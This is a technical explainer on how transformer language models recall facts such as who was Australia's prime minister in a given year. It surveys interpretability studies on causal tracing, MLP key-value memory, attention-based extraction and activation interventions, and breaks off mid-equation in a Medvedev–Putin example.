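# How a language model recalls who was prime minister of Australia in a given year, and how editing its intermediate features changes the name

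## The question, and the parts of a transformer that answer it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one piece at a time. Given the prompt "The prime minister of Australia in 2011 was", it can continue with "Julia Gillard" without using a web search or database. The name comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. Factual recall here means producing a fact from the weights when the prompt does not contain it.

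Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, try to find the internal quantities that lead a model to recall a name. They then change those quantities partway through the computation and check whether the model gives a different name. The Australian question is a constructed example, and no known published experiment tests it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports many experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, using countries, animals, sports and composers. Statements here about Gillard or Rudd inside a model therefore illustrate a mechanism, and the measured results all concern other facts.

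### From the prompt to a score for every token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokenizers split "2011" into single digits, so it differs from "2013" only in the last token. The model initially represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that they pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each contributes an update. Leaving out some normalization steps, the vector $h$ at position $t$ changes from layer $\ell$ to the next like this:

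$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \text{attention}_{\ell,t} + \text{MLP}_{\ell,t}$$

The vector usually holds several thousand numbers, according to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The article's demonstrations use Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains many heads, and a head at position $t$ takes a weighted sum over the positions up to and including its own:

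$$\text{head}(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, h_{\ell,s}$$

The numbers $A_{t,s}$ measure how much the head draws from each position $s$, and the model recomputes them for every prompt. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head copies, is part of the model's fixed weights.

The condition $s \le t$ means that a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens. Since "Australia" comes before the year, at every layer the vector at "Australia" is the same whether the prompt continues with 2011 or 2013. The model may retrieve information about Australian prime ministers at that position, but it can select one by year only at the year or at "was". This restriction disappears if the prompt is "In 2011, the prime minister of Australia was", because the year then comes before "Australia".

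The MLP processes each position separately, so it can use information from other tokens only if attention has already brought it there. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to the leading account of factual recall, MLP layers supply much of the stored knowledge about a subject.

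After the last layer, the model takes the vector at "was", normalizes it, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ (the "unembedding") with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Julia" scores 14, "Kevin" 12 and "Tony" 10, and that every other token scores far lower. The probabilities are then about 87, 12 and 1.6 percent. If an experimenter changes something inside the model that raises the score of "Kevin" by 1.5, its probability triples to about 37 percent. "Julia" still leads, so a model that always outputs its top token gives the same answer as before. This result would be a failure in an experiment that counts only changed answers, but a large effect in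 one that measures probabilities. Published success rates therefore depend on which measure a study used.

After producing a token, the model appends it to the text and runs again. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a standard transformer can compute for longer than its fixed number of layers allows only by writing intermediate results into the text. A model that writes a list of prime ministers with their dates can then copy the name from that list instead of recalling it. A prompt that ends in "was" encourages the model to give the name immediately, in which case it has to complete the whole retrieval in a single pass through the layers.

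### Activations, features and interventions

An activation is a value, or a vector of values, that the model computes on one particular input, such as the residual-stream vector at "was" halfway through the layers. Weights, such as the matrix $W_U$, stay the same across inputs. Changing "2011" to "2008" in the prompt therefore changes the activations from the year onward but not the weights.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept, such as a country or a person. It would be convenient if the model had one unit for Gillard and another for Rudd, but networks rarely work that way. As *J-Space* explains, a concept usually spreads over many units, while a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. What often does work, approximately, is to treat an activation as a sum of a fairly small number of directions, each present in some amount:

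$$h \approx c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_k v_k$$

At "was", one of these directions might represent Australia, another political office, another Gillard, and others grammatical information, such as how likely a proper noun is to come next. Models appear to represent many more features than a vector has dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so a change along the Gillard direction will slightly change other features too. This is one reason edits to activations seldom change only the intended feature.

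An intervention is a change to an activation during a run, made to see its effect on the output. The researcher alters the vector at a chosen layer and position, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. The simplest alteration adds some amount $\alpha$ of a feature, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. Another removes the feature by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. A third replaces the whole vector with one from a different prompt. In the Australian example, a researcher could record the vector at "was" when the year is 2008 and insert it into the run for 2011. If the model then outputs "Kevin" instead of "Julia", the inserted vector carried enough information to determine the name. This would not show that a Rudd feature caused the change, because the same vector also carries whatever the model has computed about the year.

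Researchers can also switch off a component of the model. Gurnee and colleagues did this to test whether particular attention heads carry concepts forward through a text. They added a concept's direction to the activations across a user's message and later asked the model which concept it detected. The model named the right one at a rate of 0.54. They then silenced 1 percent of the heads in the middle layers, choosing those whose weights looked best suited to relaying such directions, and the rate fell to 0.09. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower it. At least for this task, a small group of heads moved the concept from where it entered to where the model needed it.

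### Names that span several tokens

"Julia Gillard" is at least two tokens in most vocabularies and may well be three, say "Julia", "Gill" and "ard". The model never scores the full name in one step. Its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{Julia Gillard}) = P(\text{Julia}) \times P(\text{Gill} \mid \text{Julia}) \times P(\text{ard} \mid \text{Julia Gill})$$

The model predicts each token of a name from the prompt and the name's earlier tokens. When an experimenter reports that an intervention changed a name, the intervention often changed the first token, and the rest followed from it. After "The prime minister of Australia in 2011 was Kevin", the model will almost certainly continue with "Rudd".

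Scoring only the first token of a name is enough to identify Julia Gillard, since no other Australian prime minister has been called Julia. But it can't distinguish Malcolm Turnbull from Malcolm Fraser, or John Howard from John Gorton, John McEwen or John Curtin.

The problem is worse when the name is an intermediate step and never appears in the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and the model outputs "Russian". Their main method assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary, chosen because adding it tends to make the model produce that token, on average over many texts. The method therefore has directions for fragments such as "tch" but none for the whole name "Tchaikovsky". Swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not change the answer.

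They got further with a direction for the whole word. For each word $w$ on a list, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get $\mu_w$, subtracted the average $\mu$ for all words, and corrected for the way activations vary together:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Exchanging the "Tchaikovsky" vector for the "Beethoven" vector changed "Russian" to "German", and the reverse exchange worked on a Beethoven prompt. In a test on 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with multi-token names, the single-token method succeeded much less often on the multi-token names, while the whole-word method had no such drop.

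The whole-word vectors come from contexts in which the word is about to appear, and the researchers found that readings based on them sometimes show the final answer and miss the steps before it. Still, the composer result is a good reason for caution about Gillard. If a tokenizer splits her surname and an intervention on "Gill" does nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks a feature for her, because the experimenter may have used a vector that represents her poorly.

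### Who held the office, and when

The Australian case makes a useful example because the office changed hands so often in a short period.

| Prime minister | Took office | Left office | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Howard | 11 March 1996 | 3 December 2007 | Liberal |
| Kevin Rudd | 3 December 2007 | 24 June 2010 | Labor |
| Julia Gillard | 24 June 2010 | 27 June 2013 | Labor |
| Kevin Rudd (second term) | 27 June 2013 | 18 September 2013 | Labor |
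| Tony Abbott | 18 September 2013 | 15 September 2015 | Liberal |
| Malcolm Turnbull | 15 September 2015 | 24 August 2018 | Liberal |
| Scott Morrison | 24 August 2018 | 23 May 2022 | Liberal |
| Anthony Albanese | 23 May 2022 | in office | Labor |

Gillard governed for the whole of 2011, so the 2011 prompt has one right answer. The 2013 prompt has three, because Gillard governed until late June, Rudd for the next 83 days, and Abbott from 18 September. Of the sixteen calendar years from 2007 to 2022, ten had one prime minister, five had two, and only 2013 had three. An intervention that changed "Gillard" to "Abbott" would make the answer wrong on the 2011 prompt. Both names are correct on the 2013 prompt, so scoring outputs only as right or wrong would not detect the change.

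Rudd served twice, before and after Gillard, so a model cannot get his years right by treating the prime ministers as a sequence in which each name occupies one stretch of time. He was also foreign minister under Gillard from September 2010 to February 2012, and Abbott led the opposition throughout 2011, so texts about Australian politics in that year often mention all three. A model that had learned only which names tend to occur near "Australia" and "2011" could plausibly answer with any of them.

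This also limits what a list of active features can show. Gurnee and colleagues caution that their method identifies which concepts are present in an activation but not how they fit together. Features for Gillard, Rudd, prime minister and foreign minister could all be active at "was", and the list would be the same whether Gillard or Rudd was prime minister.

There are three questions about the prompt. The first is which positions and layers retrieve the name, and how the year narrows several office-holders down to one. The second is which active features cause the model to output "Gillard", since some may be present without affecting the answer. The third is what happens when a researcher overwrites one of these features with one for another prime minister. Replacing the Gillard feature with one for Rudd should change the name and leave the governing party as Labor, whereas replacing it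 with one for Abbott should change both, provided that the later layers use the new name as they would have used the old one.

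## How the model looks up what it knows about a subject

Studies of factual recall usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" contains the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", and the relation, "is in the country of", and the model has to produce the attribute, France. In the Australian prompt, the subject is Australia, the relation is "prime minister of" and the attribute is Gillard. The answer also depends on the year, whose role the next section covers. The experiments below mostly use facts without dates.

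### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP block's two matrix multiplications, with the nonlinear function between them, amount to a sum over the block's hidden units:

$$m = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the block, $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $b_i$ is a constant, $v_i$ is a column of the second matrix, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns negative numbers into roughly zero. Each unit compares $x$ with its key $k_i$. If they match well enough, the unit adds its value $v_i$ to the residual stream, in proportion to how well they match. Mor Geva and three co-authors proposed this interpretation in 2021, which is why researchers often call MLP layers key-value memories.

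Suppose the current token is "Jordan", and $x$ has only two entries. The first is 1 if the current token is "Jordan", and the second is 1 if the previous token is "Michael" (attention has to bring that information over). Two hidden units with invented weights are then enough to separate the basketball player from the country:

| Unit | Key | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1.5 | 4 × basketball + 2 × Chicago |
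| 2 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | 4 × Amman |

After "Michael Jordan", $x$ is (1, 1). The input to unit 1 is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the input to unit 2 is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which $\sigma$ turns into 0. The block therefore adds 2 times the basketball direction and 1 times the Chicago direction. After "the capital of Jordan", $x$ is (1, 0), so only unit 2 is active, and the block adds 2 times the Amman direction.

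A real block has thousands of hidden units, and a fact need not belong to any one of them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the whole pattern of hidden-unit activity as the key. If the columns of $K$ are the keys for many subjects and the columns of $V$ are the vectors the block should return for them, then the second matrix $W$ has to satisfy

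$$WK \approx V$$

The matrix $W$ can exactly map every key to its stored value as long as the keys are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more keys than hidden units. With more keys, $W$ is a best fit, and the stored facts interfere with one another.

In this version the key stands for the subject alone. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a one-layer model, instead uses the sum of a subject vector $s$ and a relation vector $r$ as the key, and squares each hidden unit's input. For a unit with weights $w$ this gives

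$$(w\cdot(s+r))^2 = (w\cdot s)^2 + (w\cdot r)^2 + 2\,(w\cdot s)(w\cdot r)$$

The last term is large only if the unit matches both the subject and the relation, so a block of such units can return the one attribute that belongs to the pair. A trained model could use either design. With subject keys, it retrieves many facts about Australia together and has to select one later, whereas with combined keys it can retrieve the prime ministers directly.

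In a rival account, the MLP doesn't store the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes. The vector for each subject came to hold a sum of that subject's attributes, and a small MLP used the relation to pick one of them. The researchers then gave the model entirely new pairings, with subject vectors initialized to match, and kept the MLP frozen. The MLP still selected the right attributes, so it had learned a general selection procedure.

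This was a controlled toy setting, and both accounts may be partly right in a large model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the early and middle layers look up facts and add them to the subject's vector, and that a relation then selects from that vector in roughly the way Ravfogel and colleagues describe.

### Causal tracing

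The formula shows how an MLP could store facts, but not that trained models use it for this. Meng and colleagues looked for evidence with a method they called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record every activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
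2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, at three times the natural spread of such vectors. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite one activation, at one position and layer, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

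The indirect effect of an activation is the amount of probability that its restoration recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The researchers repeat the third run for every position and layer to map where the model holds information that matters for the answer.

They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. Activations late in the network at the final token also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction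 is computed from them.

A restored vector at "Needle" contains everything the model has computed at that position, including which building it is, so the recovery doesn't prove that the vector already contained "Seattle". To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the vector but held the later MLP blocks at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had very little effect, while restoring higher layers still worked about as well as before. This suggests that a clean vector in the low layers is useful only because later MLPs process it, and that most of this processing is complete by the higher layers. Holding the attention blocks at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

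I would expect the same experiment on the Australian prompt to give a similar map, with a peak at "Australia".

Such a map would show where information about the country matters, but not how the model gets from the country to one person's name. Meng and colleagues also used their map to choose which weights to edit, in an experiment described in a later section.

### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

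Causal tracing locates activations that matter but does not show how information travels from them to the output. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced that route in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The study used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly.

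Only attention moves information between positions, so the researchers blocked attention from the last position to certain earlier ones. They set the scores for those connections to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the resulting attention weights zero. They did this in several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), because information blocked in one layer could otherwise get through in the next.

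Blocking information from the subject's tokens to the last position in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the effect coming from earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and the subject later. The order was the same for prompts that mention the relation before the subject, as the Australian prompt does.

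They then examined what the subject's vector contains by the time the last position draws on it. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the list from a late layer of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To measure how closely the list related to the subject, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were among them. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. The average of the subject's initial token vectors gave only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J, so the layers add most of this information.

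Early MLP blocks add most of the information about the subject. When the researchers set the MLP updates at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive early layers, the share of related words in GPT-2 fell by about 88 percent. Setting the attention updates to zero instead reduced it by less than 30 percent.

In the last step, the model extracts one attribute from the enriched vector. Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to each update that an attention block adds at the last position, and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP updates. When they blocked attention to the subject, the rate for attention updates fell to 30.2 percent. The right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads did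 more than copy whatever was most prominent there.

In this account, recall has three steps. MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of its last token, attention carries the relation to the last position, and later attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute. The evidence is weakest for the third step, because the researchers found no extraction by attention in about a third of the prompts. They also acknowledge that the logit lens is approximate, especially in early layers.

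Retrieving dozens of facts makes sense even when the prompt needs only one. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has no access at the token "Jordan" to the words that follow, which might be about his sport, his team or his birthplace. What it writes at that position has to be useful for all of these continuations, so it can look up "basketball" and "Chicago" together and leave the choice to later tokens. In the Australian prompt, "prime minister of" comes before "Australia", so the model could in principle retrieve only prime ministers there. However, Rohweder and colleagues, summarizing the mechanistic studies, describe the lookup as depending largely on the subject's name and less on the preceding context. If that holds here too, the vector at "Australia" also contains information about Canberra, kangaroos and the dollar.

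By 2026 researchers treated much of this as the standard picture. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it canonical but notes later refinements, including the finding that experimenters can isolate the relation information at the final token and transplant it into another prompt. *Beyond Importance* (2026) supports the late subject-retrieval step with a different intervention. The researchers swapped a component's output between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small and scored how sensitive the answer was to the swap. For the attention block in layer 9, the score was 0.067 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation but 0.014 when they shared a subject, so that block was evidently carrying information about the subject. For the first MLP block, the score fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared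 a subject. Early MLPs thus do some processing of the relation as well, which the three-step account mostly leaves out.

### Recall as a sum of weak contributions

Attributes of the subject that the prompt doesn't ask for often score high at the output, which would be unexpected if attention heads extracted only the requested attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) explains this by arguing that several mechanisms each raise the scores of a different group of tokens, and that the right answer scores highest because it belongs to more than one group.

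Their method relies on the residual stream being a sum. Leaving aside normalization, the score of a token $a$ is the sum of what each component contributes to it:

$$z_a \approx \sum_c W_U[a] \cdot c$$

where $c$ runs over the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks, and $W_U[a]$ is the row of the output matrix for $a$. Since a head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could also split its contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

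In Pythia-2.8b, an open model, they found heads that attend mainly to the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raised "basketball". Other heads attend mainly to the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP blocks at the last position also raise many answers of the type the relation calls for. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", with invented numbers and only two of these mechanisms, the sum might look like this:

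| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From heads that attend to "Colosseum" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From heads that attend to "country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The subject heads score Italy and Rome equally, and the relation heads score Italy and Spain equally, but the total puts Italy two points ahead. The softmax then makes Italy about seven times as probable as Rome. This may be why models can have heads that also raise the scores of wrong answers, since small increases have little effect once the right answer is well ahead.

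The study used a small handwritten dataset and counted the model as correct if the right attribute was among its ten top-scoring tokens. There was also preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Still, the result affects what to expect from interventions. If several mechanisms raise the score of "Julia", removing one may leave the answer unchanged even if that mechanism contributed to it.

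In the Australian case, the simple account leaves out the role of the year. Heads that attend to "prime minister of" might raise the scores of Gillard, Rudd, Howard and perhaps Blair, while heads that attend to "Australia" might raise those of the same three Australians and Canberra. Adding these contributions ranks the three Australians above Blair and Canberra, but it can't identify the right one unless some contribution also depends on the year.

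Chughtai and colleagues connect their findings with the reversal curse, the observation that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A". A lookup that starts from the vector for A and returns B does not work in reverse. A model could therefore use one lookup to name Gillard from "Australia" and "2011" and another to recall that Gillard was Australia's prime minister, so editing the first might not affect the second.

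### Relations as linear maps

Whatever the individual heads do, their combined effect might be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one matrix per relation could replace everything between the subject's vector and the answer. For a relation $r$ and a subject vector $s$ from a middle layer, they approximated the final vector by

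$$\text{LRE}_r(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ is the average of the Jacobians computed for eight example subjects. Each Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that shows how a small change in the subject's vector changes the final vector. A similar average gives $b_r$. $W_r$ underestimates how much the output changes, and the constant $\beta$, usually above 1, corrects for this.

A map for "plays the instrument" should then turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that yields "trumpet", and the vector for Cat Stevens into one that yields "guitar". The researchers built maps for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and measured how often the map and the full model gave the same first token. For almost half of the relations, the two agreed on more than 60 percent of subjects. The maps worked much less well on the subject's initial vector, before the layers had enriched it, which fits the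 three-step account. They also did badly on some relations, including the one between companies and their chief executives.

The pattern persists in newer models. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B and found 87.5 percent agreement for capital cities but only 7.5 percent for the names of people's fathers. They then tried to predict these differences without using the relation. They computed averaged Jacobians for subjects in the neutral prompt "... is known for" and checked how highly the resulting readout ranked the model's answer to each specific question. Across 28 relations, these ranks correlated with the success of the linear maps at 0.74, and the correlation also appeared in the six other models they tested. A linear map seems to work well mainly when the attribute is already prominent in the subject's vector.

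They chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects that they scored, so the agreement rates are somewhat too high. Comparing only the first token of each answer can also inflate the rates. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, and a map can match that token without identifying the university.

The maps did even worse than the readout predicted for fathers, mothers and chief executives. Each of these relations has hundreds of possible answers, and almost every subject has a different one. The relation between countries and prime ministers is similar, and prime ministers, like chief executives, change over time. A single linear map from "Australia" to "Gillard" would therefore probably work poorly, and without the year as an input it could give only one name for Australia. The model could still recall the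 fact even if the map failed, because Hernandez and colleagues found several relations that the full model answered reliably although no good linear map existed.

### A lookup at the last token

In the three-step account, most of the lookup happens at the subject's own token. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different process, in which attention first moves the subject's name to the last position, where a later MLP converts it into the answer. The paper compares this to calling a function such as get_capital(X) with France as the argument.

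Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 225 prompts about the capitals of 15 countries. When they read the last position with the output matrix, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads had the largest positive effect on the right answer. Both attended mostly to the country's name, and the more they attended to it, the more of the name's direction they wrote to the last position (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90).

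A model adds the outputs of all its heads with equal weight, so these two have to stand out somehow. Lv and colleagues proposed that the following MLP amplifies some heads and cancels others. They approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs plus a constant vector:

$$\tilde m = b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $r$ the residual stream entering the layer. In layer 9, the head that carries the country's name received a weight of +0.08, so the MLP slightly strengthened it, while another head received −0.64, so the MLP removed most of its output. According to the paper, the constant $b$ in certain deep layers contains the push towards capital cities that completes the function. When the researchers replaced the MLP outputs with these approximations, the model's predictions changed only modestly.

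The two accounts are partly compatible. One of the two heads in GPT-2 small could map some countries to their capitals by itself, even from the country's initial vector, so it performed part of the lookup while moving the name. Lv and colleagues report the same broad steps in models up to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so the difference is probably not limited to very small models. Models may look up different facts in different ways. Where to intervene on the Australian prompt depends on where the lookup happens, since an MLP at "was" could use the country, the office and the year together, whereas a lookup at "Australia" cannot use the year.

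### Which findings hold in newer models

Most of these studies used models from 2019 to 2023. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing and related tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models they tested are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model.

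In every model family, early layers at the subject's last token mattered for recall. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLP outputs recovered the answer best, as in the original work. In Qwen 2.5 and the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, which was more striking than the MLP effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions.

A second test did not agree. The researchers took the layers with the most concentrated effects, held either the attention or the MLP output there at its corrupted value, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

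| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLP held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

MLPs matter more than attention in every model on this test, including Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can reach the same position by another path. So they ran a third test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many subject-related words remained in the vector. In this test, removing early attention substantially reduced the count in the Qwen-based models.

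They conclude that Qwen models store facts in early attention layers more than GPT models do, but the evidence seems too mixed to support that. Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in the third test, one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results, and each test used only 100 facts per model. The results may also have a simpler explanation. To recognize "Michael Jordan" at the token "Jordan", a model needs attention to bring in information from the earlier token "Michael". Removing early attention would then prevent the lookup even if an MLP stored every fact about him. The researchers also list differences in how models tokenize subjects as a possible cause. Testing only single-token subjects such as "Australia" would help separate the two explanations.

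The finding that has held up best is therefore that models assemble information about a subject at its last token, in fairly early layers. The claim that MLPs do nearly all of this is less well supported outside the GPT and Llama families.

### Retrieving a name that is already in the prompt

The model doesn't need this lookup if the prompt contains the answer. For example, if the prompt is "Howard governed in 2005, Rudd governed in 2008, Gillard governed in 2011. Who governed in 2011?", the model can find the name in the text. It could do the same with invented names that its weights contain nothing about.

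*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes three ways a model might do this. In the positional mechanism, the model finds that 2011 is in the third clause and takes the name from that clause. In the lexical mechanism, it searches for the clause that contains "2011". In the reflexive mechanism, it has already linked the year to the word "Gillard" and follows a direct pointer to that word. The pointer is needed in sentences like the one above because the name comes before the year, so the vector at "Gillard" can't contain "2011".

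To tell these apart, the researchers used two prompts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers recorded the activation vector at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the model's run on the first prompt. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector means "second clause", "ale" if it means "the clause with Ann", and "pie" if it points to the word "pie".

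All three mechanisms occurred in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in Gemma 2 2B. A formula combining all three matched that model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, while position alone reached 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely.

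In a control experiment, the researchers changed the second prompt to say that Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the first prompt. Inserting the vector from just before retrieval no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, because the pointer had nothing to point to. Inserting the vector from one layer later did produce "cod", because that vector carried the answer itself. If an experimenter lists Rudd and Gillard in the prompt and then changes the answer from one to the other, the change may only have redirected a pointer. A test of recall from the weights has to keep the candidate names out of the prompt.

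## How the year picks one name among several office-holders

Seven people have been prime minister of Australia since John Howard took office in 1996, so the country and the office narrow the answer to several names but not to one. A GPT-2 small feature listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model features, suggests how a model can represent such a group. The feature's direction raises the output score of "Abbott" most, followed by "Turnbull" and "Rudd". The feature comes from the residual stream before the first layer, where attention has not yet moved any information between tokens, so it can't depend on a year elsewhere in the prompt. Later computation must select one of the names.

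### Word order

When the year comes after the country, as in "The prime minister of Australia in 2011 was", the model can select a name only at the year or at "was". It can select one as early as "Australia" if the prompt starts with the year.

Interventions should therefore have different results under the two orders. Suppose we take the vector at "Australia" from the run with 2008 and insert it into the run with 2011. This does nothing if the year comes last, because the two vectors are identical. If the year comes first, it should move the answer from "Julia" towards "Kevin", to the extent that the model has used the year by then. A researcher who tried only the prompt with the year last might wrongly conclude that the vector at "Australia" plays no part in recalling the name.

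Blocking attention from "was" to the year in every layer should produce the opposite pattern. If the year comes last, no token comes between it and "was", so the block removes all information about the year and the model has to give the same answer for 2008 and 2011. If the year comes first, information about it can still reach "was" through "Australia" or "prime minister of".

### Adding up evidence for a name

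The simplest way to use the three clues would be to add them, as in the additive account of recall. Each name would get one point for an association with Australia, one for the office of prime minister, and one for 2011. The last two columns of the table add a point for having been prime minister in 2011.

| Name | Australia | Prime minister | 2011 | Total | Prime minister in 2011 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
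| Gillard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rudd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Abbott | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Howard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cameron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Rudd and Abbott each get as many points as Gillard from the separate clues. Rudd was foreign minister in 2011 and prime minister in other years, while Abbott led the opposition in 2011 and became prime minister in 2013. Giving one clue more weight doesn't help, since all three match every clue. Only the joint feature for office and year, which represents being prime minister in 2011, separates Gillard from the other two. That feature also matches David Cameron, the British prime minister at the time, so the model still needs the point for Australia to rank Gillard above him.

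A model could avoid the tie with unequal points. Texts about 2011 might link the year more strongly with Gillard than with Rudd, in which case 2011 could add 2 to her score and only 1 to his. But separate points cannot work in general, as a Russian example shows. In 2009 Dmitry Medvedev was president and Vladimir Putin was prime minister, and by 2013 they had exchanged offices. Let $D$ be Medvedev's score minus Putin's. If the office and the year contribute separately, then $D = c + o(\text{office}) + y(\text{year})$, and it follows that

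$$D(\text{president}, 2009) + D(\text{PM}, 2013) = D(\text{president}, 2013) + D(\text{PM}, 2009)$$

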